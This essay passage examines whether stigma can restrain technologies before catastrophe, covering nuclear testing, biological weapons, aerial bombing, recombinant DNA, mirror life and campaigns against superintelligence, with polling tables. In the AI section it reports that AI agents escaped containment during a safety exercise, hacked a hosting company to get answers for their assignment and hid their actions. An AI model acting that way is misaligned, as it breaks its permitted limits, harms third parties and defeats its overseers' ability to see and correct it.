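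Stigma therefore seems to work together with detection. Stigma also explains why governments deny tests when accused, and why the United States has for decades honoured a treaty its Senate rejected. It isn't strong enough to be a taboo in the strict sense, because governments openly discuss when they would test again. In 2018 the first Trump administration pledged not to resume testing "unless necessary to ensure the safety and effectiveness" of the arsenal, a condition that, like the "not yet" of the gene-editing guidelines, allows for a later change of policy.

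### The norm in late 2026

Russia weakened the treaty first, in November 2023, when President Vladimir Putin withdrew Russia's ratification. He argued that Russia should be in the same position as the United States. Russia remains a signatory and said it would test only if the United States did.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that, because of other countries' programmes, he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American nuclear weapons, which it does constantly by non-explosive means. Some people thought Trump meant missiles, and later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear what he meant. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied any plan for explosive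 tests. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in September 2026 that the United States had carried out no explosive tests and that Trump had not repeated the statement.

On 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired, the State Department official Thomas DiNanno made a more specific accusation, that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test-ban treaty. China said the charge was groundless and a pretext for American tests.

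The evidence is inconclusive. Floyd's network recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart, more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Floyd said they were too small for the network to establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a pattern that either an explosion or an earthquake could produce, and it would neither confirm nor refute the charge. A statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cites Floyd in China's defence, saying that his network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but this is weak evidence against an explosion too small for the network to detect. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, notes that no other government had confirmed the accusation but that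 it fits earlier speculation by independent experts.

Inspectors can visit the site of a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force, and both the accuser and the accused are among the states preventing that. The United States has responded partly by improving its own detection. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognize muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). Atwood and Winkie (2026) report that the United States and China are also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

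For its part, Russia accused the United States in September of preparing nuclear tests, according to *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026), from the state-controlled outlet RT en Español. In November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said Russia was keeping to the moratorium and would respond if the United States broke it, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). The same month Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China issued a joint declaration promising dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

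Supporters of nuclear testing speak openly. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, wants the US to test so that it can find out how modern technology would survive a nuclear blast (Bolt, 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). People treat a real taboo as dangerous even to contemplate, and Luckey's campaign shows that many Americans no longer see testing that way, if they ever did. The Arms Control Association still expects strong public and congressional opposition to any attempt to resume testing.

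### The ban on biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention restricts weapons at a much earlier stage than a test ban does. Its members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. The list omits research and use, although the Geneva Protocol had already banned use in 1925 and the convention's preamble calls it "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The convention is therefore nearly the reverse of the nuclear taboo, which restrains use but not development.

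In November 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon's advisers also thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy the American programme. Moral revulsion made the decision popular, but the government did not much want the weapons.

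According to Trager, low demand for biological weapons, which governments thought less effective on the battlefield than gas, also helps explain why the convention has no inspectors, unlike the chemical one. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

Inspection would also be difficult, since a state may study dangerous microbes to protect its people. Scharre and Lamberth explain that, more generally, transparency reassures rivals but can also expose a country's weaknesses to them. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

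### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three sponsors. Around the time it signed, its leaders approved a large expansion of its biological weapons work, and in the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as part of the civilian drug industry. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

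In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused it of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in 1980, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody could inspect the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin, the local Communist Party chief at the time of the accident, finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

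Western governments learned the scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British leaders raised the matter with Gorbachev in private instead of condemning the Soviet Union publicly, partly because they did not want to damage him. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992 and agreed to visits by American and British experts, but these stopped within a few years and never reached the main military laboratories. The US State Department still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

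Other members cheated on a smaller scale. South Africa's apartheid government, which had joined the convention in 1975, ran a secret chemical and biological programme from the early 1980s. Iraq had signed but not ratified it when it developed biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors uncovered that work only because Iraq's defeat gave them unusual powers.

### Stigma without detection

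The Soviet Union kept to the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests for the rest of its existence, apart from some leaks from underground explosions, but violated the Biological Weapons Convention almost as soon as it signed. Much the same leaders made both choices and faced condemnation over both weapons. The biggest difference was that they knew other countries would detect an atmospheric test but had good reason to think nobody would find the biological weapons laboratories. They also gave up less by obeying the test ban, since they could still test underground.

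The stigma on biological weapons still made a difference. A government that cannot admit to having a weapon cannot use it to threaten an enemy, show it off in a parade or sell it openly. The Soviet Union also had to deceive its own scientists and the public, and it lost secrets when insiders defected. Trager concedes that nobody can know what states would have built without the convention, but thinks some leaders would probably have used these weapons more, because they were willing to shock their enemies and their own people. The stigma seems to have limited the use of biological weapons in war and diplomacy more than it limited their development.

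It also restrained the rivals unequally. The United States gave up its programme, while the Soviet Union enlarged its own. Without a way to detect violations, a stigma restrains only the governments that share the moral objection or fear their own press and legislature. In an open society, the risk of exposure at home can partly replace foreign inspectors. In 2001, American reporters revealed secret biological defence projects that some experts thought had come close to breaking the convention.

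Yet the American response is hard to reconcile with the argument that rivals force each other to keep developing weapons. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating in 1980 and had strong evidence by 1989, but it never restarted its own offensive programme. It could hold back because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs.

Below the 500-ton limit, the norm against nuclear tests depends on stigma in much the same way, helped by intelligence and whatever local instruments detect. An American president threatened to resume testing over an unproven suspicion of tests below that limit. Nuclear tests are worth more to the United States than biological weapons were, so its government is less willing to tolerate a rival that may be cheating.

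## Whether stigma can come before a catastrophe

Protests against atmospheric nuclear tests grew after fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and governments forbade the development of chemical weapons only after gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. Many people conclude that a norm can take hold only after such a shock, which would mean that stigma always comes too late to prevent the first disaster.

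### Victims, images and proof

It is difficult to persuade people to give up a useful technology, because those who want it know what they stand to lose, while those it might harm are often unaware of the danger. Victims prove the harm, and photographs of them reach people who would never read a technical report. In the summer of 1962 a bill to tighten the testing of medicines was stuck in the US Congress. Then the press published pictures of babies born with stunted limbs after their mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide, and the bill became law in October.

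Before a technology has victims, a government can always ask for proof of harm. The delegates who discussed gas shells at The Hague in 1899 were trying to ban something nobody had yet developed, and the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody could show the shells to be inhumane. In a 2018 passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre writes that states often don't understand how terrible a weapon is until they see it on the battlefield. Another passage in the collection notes that the people who first tried to control atomic energy had seen it destroy cities, and warns that future technologies may not produce "visceral harms" in time.

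But a shock is not always enough. In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, an American government report proposed a UN agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that made bomb material. Officials and much of the public took the proposal seriously, but their support was "tenuous and fleeting", in a phrase quoted by AI Safety Fundamentals, and the Soviet Union rejected the version the United States put to the UN. The link between disasters and norms may also look stronger than it is, since people forget successful restraint, as Maas argues.

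The case for acting early is that fewer people have a stake in the technology. In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people can still change a technology's course while it is young but do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too many others depend on it. Scharre thinks this ignorance can even help a ban on a new weapon, because a government that cannot tell how useful the weapon will be may not want to risk starting an arms race over it.

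### Rules made before the harm

Lawyers use the term ex ante regulation for rules that governments make about a technology that does not yet exist or that few people have used. In 2025 a group of international relations scholars studied governments' attempts to regulate explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers in this way.

Governments face two kinds of pressure. Instrumental drivers are judgments about a weapon's military benefit, and normative drivers are moral arguments about the harm it does. An early ban has the best chance when governments expect little benefit and the moral objection is strong. But before a weapon has been used in battle, judgments of its benefit and harm are both guesses, so campaigners and generals can try to influence them.

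A state may support banning a weapon because it expects the weapon to be useful to other states. In 1899 Britain refused to give up bombing from balloons, and the British field marshal Lord Wolseley wanted the army to explore it. By 1907 Britain had begun to fear that aircraft would undermine its naval supremacy, so it supported extending the ban. France, Germany and Italy, which were ahead in aviation, opposed the extension.

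Scholars argue that when a weapon has no victims yet, campaigners draw on people's horror at another weapon they already condemn. The political scientist Richard Price calls this grafting. The clearest example is the campaign against blinding lasers, which used pictures of men blinded by gas. Grafting weakens the claim that every norm needs its own catastrophe, but it does not show that norms can form without any catastrophe, since the horror in the laser campaign came from soldiers whom gas had injured. Grafting also works only if the audience sees the likeness between the two weapons.

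### Explosive bullets and their successors

The explosive bullets of the 1860s were designed to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer type also exploded on hitting softer targets, including people. The Russian government had the bullet and offered to renounce it if others did. Russia had suffered badly in the Crimean War a decade earlier, and it may also have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting the weapon.

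The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration bound only its 19 parties, and only when they fought each other. Britain had insisted on this, which left it free to use exploding bullets in colonial wars. But the declaration's preamble set out the general principle that weapons should not cause more suffering than is needed to disable a soldier.

Opponents of Britain's dum-dum bullet used the principle behind the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration against it. Britain began making the bullet in the 1890s. Ministers told Parliament that it was lawful because it expanded in the body without exploding, but they found it harder to deny that it broke the spirit of the declaration. At The Hague in 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that colonial troops needed the dum-dum because "savages" kept charging after ordinary bullets had hit them. The conference banned it anyway, partly by analogy with St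 Petersburg. Several delegations were happy to deprive Britain of an advantage. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 out of concern for its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullet.

No disaster came between the two bans. This case fits well with the scholars' main claim that early rules, even narrow or cynical ones, give later campaigners something to build on. The stakes were modest, though, because an army that gives up expanding bullets still has ordinary ones.

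### Bombing from the air

The scholars also apply this claim to rules that failed. They think governments should judge an early rule first by whether it stopped the weapon and then by what later governments built on it. Bombing is the hardest test of this idea.

The 1899 ban was limited to five years because delegates expected airships would soon be able to bomb accurately. Few of the leading military powers accepted its renewal in 1907, but governments also agreed that year to forbid attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered attacks from the air. Italy dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. After the First World War, a commission of jurists drafted rules that prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians, but no government formally adopted them. In the early 1930s the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but other countries objected that anyone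 with airliners could convert them into bombers.

Governments took some account of these rules. France justified a 1915 raid on German factories by saying that they made poison gas, and the League of Nations cited the unadopted rules when it denounced the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. When President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments on 1 September 1939 to spare civilians, Britain, France and Germany all agreed.

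That same month German aircraft bombed Warsaw. Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities until the summer of 1940. On the night of 24 August German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany had begun months of raids on London. In February 1942 the British government told its bomber crews to aim chiefly at the morale of German civilians. American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

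The early rules delayed the bombing of some cities by about a year at most. Their clumsiness may explain this, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest, but early legal rules cannot have decided whether a norm lasted. International rules restricted both gas and bombing in 1899, and both killed people in the First World War, but in the Second World War only the norm against gas held on Europe's battlefields.

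The unadopted rules had a real legacy, but it is hard to measure. In 1963 a Tokyo court relied on them when it found the atomic bombings illegal, although it awarded the survivors nothing. Governments agreed on detailed rules for attacks from the air in 1977, but by then hundreds of thousands of people had died in air raids, and those deaths may explain the treaty at least as well as the early drafts do. A theory that counts a failed ban as the foundation of a later one is difficult to refute. The scholars apply much the same theory to the long campaign for an advance ban on autonomous weapons, which they concede seems to have failed.

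### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists have also objected to work in their own field before it hurt anyone. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists became alarmed. Two years later a simpler technique for joining DNA from different organisms made such work possible in many laboratories. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the risks, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

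In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They urged caution, but not a halt, in using DNA from animals. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signatories included the people who had developed the technique for joining DNA, so the halt would slow their own work.

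The pause had no legal force, but nobody is known to have broken it during the roughly seven months it lasted. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. They kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as experience suggested that the scientists had overestimated the risks. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

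Public alarm came after the scientists had ended their own pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, then let them resume under local rules.

The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA shows that a small research community can stop before anyone is hurt. It is weaker evidence about stigma, because the signatories thought certain experiments were premature, not shameful, and wanted to resume them safely. A researcher who defied eleven of the field's leading scientists would certainly have lost standing, but the pause was too short to test whether that threat could hold people back for long.

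### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms, and nobody has made it. Scientists worry that immune systems and natural predators, which recognize molecules partly by their shape, would not stop mirror bacteria from spreading.

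A group of scientists warned about mirror life in 1992, but others treated it as an attractive challenge. George Church, the Harvard geneticist, said in 2010 that mirror microbes could not infect people, according to *biological risk from the mirror world*. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that research funders in the United States, China and Europe supported work on complex mirror-image systems. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells.

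In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including Adamala, Agashe and Church, published a warning in *Science* titled *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. They wrote that most of them had at first doubted the risks were serious, and that some had hoped to create mirror bacteria. They concluded that nobody should create a mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence of safety emerges. They asked funders to refuse such work and governments to consider laws against it. They wanted research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting medicines, to continue without new restrictions.

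A taboo on using a weapon leaves its owner free to keep it, but an organism that multiplies by itself may be dangerous as soon as it exists, so a taboo would have to apply to creating it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) concludes that governments cannot wait for harms to appear and then deal with them, because nobody could contain the knowledge once a viable mirror organism existed.

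The warning spread quickly among scientists and official bodies. At a 2025 conference named after Asilomar, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create it, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few foreseeable benefits of mirror organisms beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* urges governments to agree on red lines well before the technology becomes feasible.

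In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium even on direct attempts to create mirror life. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe said that many of the people involved thought it was too early to act.

The main disagreement is about the neighbouring research. According to the blog essay *Mirror Life*, the biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, compares a halt now to banning alternating current before electrification. At a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published in 2026, one speaker thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, prefers clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The University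 of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a meeting where more than 125 people discussed how rules might develop alongside the science, but not whether anyone should do the work at all.

By July 2026 no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The earlier grants show that some people wanted to create one before the condemnation began, so low demand explains less here than it does for cloning, although some of the projects may have ended simply because the money ran out.

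Researchers have not yet had to give up anything they were able to do, because mirror life is still ten to thirty years away, according to Glickstein (2026) in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. Its supposed benefits are also available by other means, since chemists can make mirror-image molecules without a living organism. The norm is also conditional, as the one on recombinant DNA was. Fady wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would miss mirror bacteria, which they can do without making any. If immune systems would detect the bacteria, much of the reason for the norm would disappear.

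### What took the place of a catastrophe

| Technology | What preceded the condemnation | Who had a stake | How long the restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Alarm at a new bullet | A few armies; Russia offered to give it up | More than 150 years, loosely observed |
| Bombing from the air, 1899 | Unease about a crude, inaccurate weapon | Few in 1899, every major power by 1914 | Until 1911 |
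| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1950s | An accident and fallout | Three states at first, which could test underground instead | Since 1963 for those three |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Experts' warning | A small but fast-growing number of laboratories | About seven months |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Analogy with gas | A few armies and companies | Since 1995, with disputed breaches |
| Human reproductive cloning, 1997 | Disgust, and fear for the child | A few self-publicists and perhaps some parents | Since 1997, as far as anyone knows |
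| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | Experts' warnings | Few in 2015, at least four companies since | Three years until a breach, none known since |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Experts' warning | A few funded research groups | Two years, before anyone could do it |

Only one of these eight norms followed an accident, so the strong version of the shock argument is wrong. The list is not a fair sample, because it omits campaigns that failed before they established a norm. Still, no one kind of warning seems to produce lasting restraint reliably. For example, experts' warnings preceded both a seven-month pause and a prohibition on edited babies that most countries still uphold.

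Whether a norm against a technology lasts seems to depend more on how many people have a stake in the technology than on whether a catastrophe came first. Bombing became normal as more countries built air forces. The pause on recombinant DNA research ended as laboratories, and soon companies, saw what the technique could do, though reassuring evidence about its safety also mattered. The norms that have lasted longest apply to things that few people needed or that had substitutes, such as atmospheric nuclear tests, which countries could replace with underground ones.

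Before many people have a stake in a technology, a credible warning seems able to stigmatize it without a catastrophe. Warnings are most credible from people who would have gained from the work. Berg's group asked for a halt to experiments that its own members wanted to do, and some of the scientists who warned about mirror life had hoped to make it. Synthetic biologists writing in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* say that calling for a ban "is not something that we do often or lightly". Such an admission, like the existence of victims, counters the suspicion that critics exaggerate. Fear of familiar harms can also help to win over people who cannot judge the science. The mirror-life group compared mirror bacteria to an invasive species, and its readers had recently lived through a pandemic.

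A warning based on an estimate of risk lasts only as long as people believe the estimate. New evidence is less likely to weaken disgust, which may be one reason cloning still repels people. Neither such warnings nor disgust has yet stopped a technology that powerful governments or a large industry already relied on. Catastrophes have sometimes forced such groups to give one up, though Hiroshima did not stop the nuclear arms race.

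## Attempts to stigmatize frontier AI development

Campaigners against frontier AI have tried to act before the technology has harmed many people, as the scientists who warned about mirror life did. Their first large attempt was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk.

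No laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks he was wrong to welcome the letter, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He also thinks it weakened a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

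In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cited the letter's demand for a moratorium in a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The bill has not become law.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI tried again with a one-sentence statement. It demanded a prohibition on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could do so safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists politically diverse signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. More than 32,000 people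 had signed when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

The 2025 statement was easier to sign than the 2023 letter because it covers only superintelligence, which nobody had built, whereas the letter covered the next model that any leading laboratory would train. The statement's conditions closely resemble those the 2015 summit set for gene-edited babies, so it too proposes a rule of "not yet". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense". Most of the signatories FLI quoted talked about danger, control or consent, but the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines "immoral".

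Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that only a global authority could stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that such an authority would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labour was far easier to regulate.

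Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition about safety because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Conditions make a norm easier to join, but they also lead to disputes over who decides whether they have been met.

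### Warning shots

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, because engineers train these systems on data and cannot read their inner workings. Governments could police a ban for now because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and satellites can see the data centres. But better algorithms and smaller, cheaper hardware may soon put superintelligence within reach of groups that nobody can monitor, an example of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as it develops.

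Miotti appeals more to self-interest than to shame. He argues that no country gains from a technology that could overpower its own security forces, so if governments believed him, demand would fall without any stigma. His answer to doubts about international cooperation is weaker. He notes that no nuclear weapon has exploded in war since 1945, but this shows restraint in using nuclear weapons, not in developing them.

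Some British politicians support restricting superintelligence. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former defence secretary Des Browne calls for Britain to prohibit it at home and then build a coalition of states. Hunt, a former minister, points out in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain has regulated a technology early before, when it set standards for IVF. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have called for binding limits. Britain's support would matter because Google DeepMind is based there, but the United States and China matter most for this norm.

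In the summer of 2026, the campaigners gained incidents to point to. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged AI systems breaking into other companies' computers.

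In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti 2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The incidents frighten people who already fear a loss of control. But the victims were companies, and a break-in at a software firm produces no images comparable to the thalidomide photographs.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

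Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders's office compares these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, an example of grafting.

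*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, covers development as well as use, but its threshold is much lower than that of the FLI statement, which concerns AI that outperforms all humans. The bill includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Reason* magazine argued in November 2026 that this would criminalize today's AI. Because the ban may cover products already on sale, it is hard to present as a clear line that nobody has yet crossed.

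*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", so the term seems to carry little stigma in the White House. *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a conservative column in Townhall, argues for regulation and better security instead of a ban.

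Others want to slow development without prohibiting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by six authors, including Kokotajlo, to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade so that society has time to prepare.

### Too fast, dangerous or wrong

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys based on random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. These views don't necessarily amount to stigma, which requires the belief that building AI is wrong. People can think a technology is arriving too fast without objecting to it. They can also think it is dangerous without looking down on the people who build it, just as they can think mining is dangerous without looking down on miners.

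Few pollsters have asked about stigma against frontier AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked about the pace of development, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between policies. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults, came closest to measuring stigma.

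| View | Source and date of survey | Question or choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Worrying | Pew, June 2026, in Roser | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Dangerous | Quinnipiac, September 2026, in Roser | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
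| Should wait | FLI, 2025, in Hardin | Whether to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% yes |
| Needs rules | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Needs rules | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no rules | 63% ban, 17% no rules |
| Wrong | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% agree, 24% neither, 49.5% disagree |
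| Wrong | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | "Humanity should not have the power to create artificial intelligence" | 28.9% agree, 24.9% neither, 46.2% disagree |

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but only about a quarter think creating it is wrong whatever its benefits, and only 7 percent strongly agree that it is. People who reject this moral objection outnumber those who hold it by nearly two to one, so creating AI is far from taboo. In the same survey, 36 percent thought it would be irresponsible not to create AI, and 61 percent supported research that involves it.

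The survey may understate hostility to frontier AI. Eom and colleagues conducted it before the incidents of 2026 and gave respondents examples of AI such as self-driving cars and photo apps. People who see nothing wrong with a photo app might still condemn an attempt to build superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building it, but this opposition could come from fear or distrust of the companies rather than moral condemnation. Some existing attitudes could support a stigma, since 59 percent of Eom and colleagues' respondents said that AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed.

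Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Voters prefer a temporary ban to no rules, but they stop supporting it when offered safety standards. FLI's 64 percent may therefore include many people who would be content with strict regulation. Tegmark's claim that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is weaker still. It seems to rest on the finding that only 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo, and it counts everyone else as an opponent of the race. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

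The polls favor campaigners more on rivalry with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China, which is Trump's main argument against slowing down.

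### Objections that benefits do not remove

Psychologists can test whether an objection is moral by asking whether the person would still object if the thing turned out to be safe and useful. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, applied this test to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial.

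Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reprints the researchers' summary of their work. They analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralized slightly more than vaccines or genetically modified food, with the sharpest rise just after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 percent less, and their moral conviction preceded this behaviour by up to 573 days. That order suggests the conviction affects use, although a third factor such as occupation or politics could affect both.

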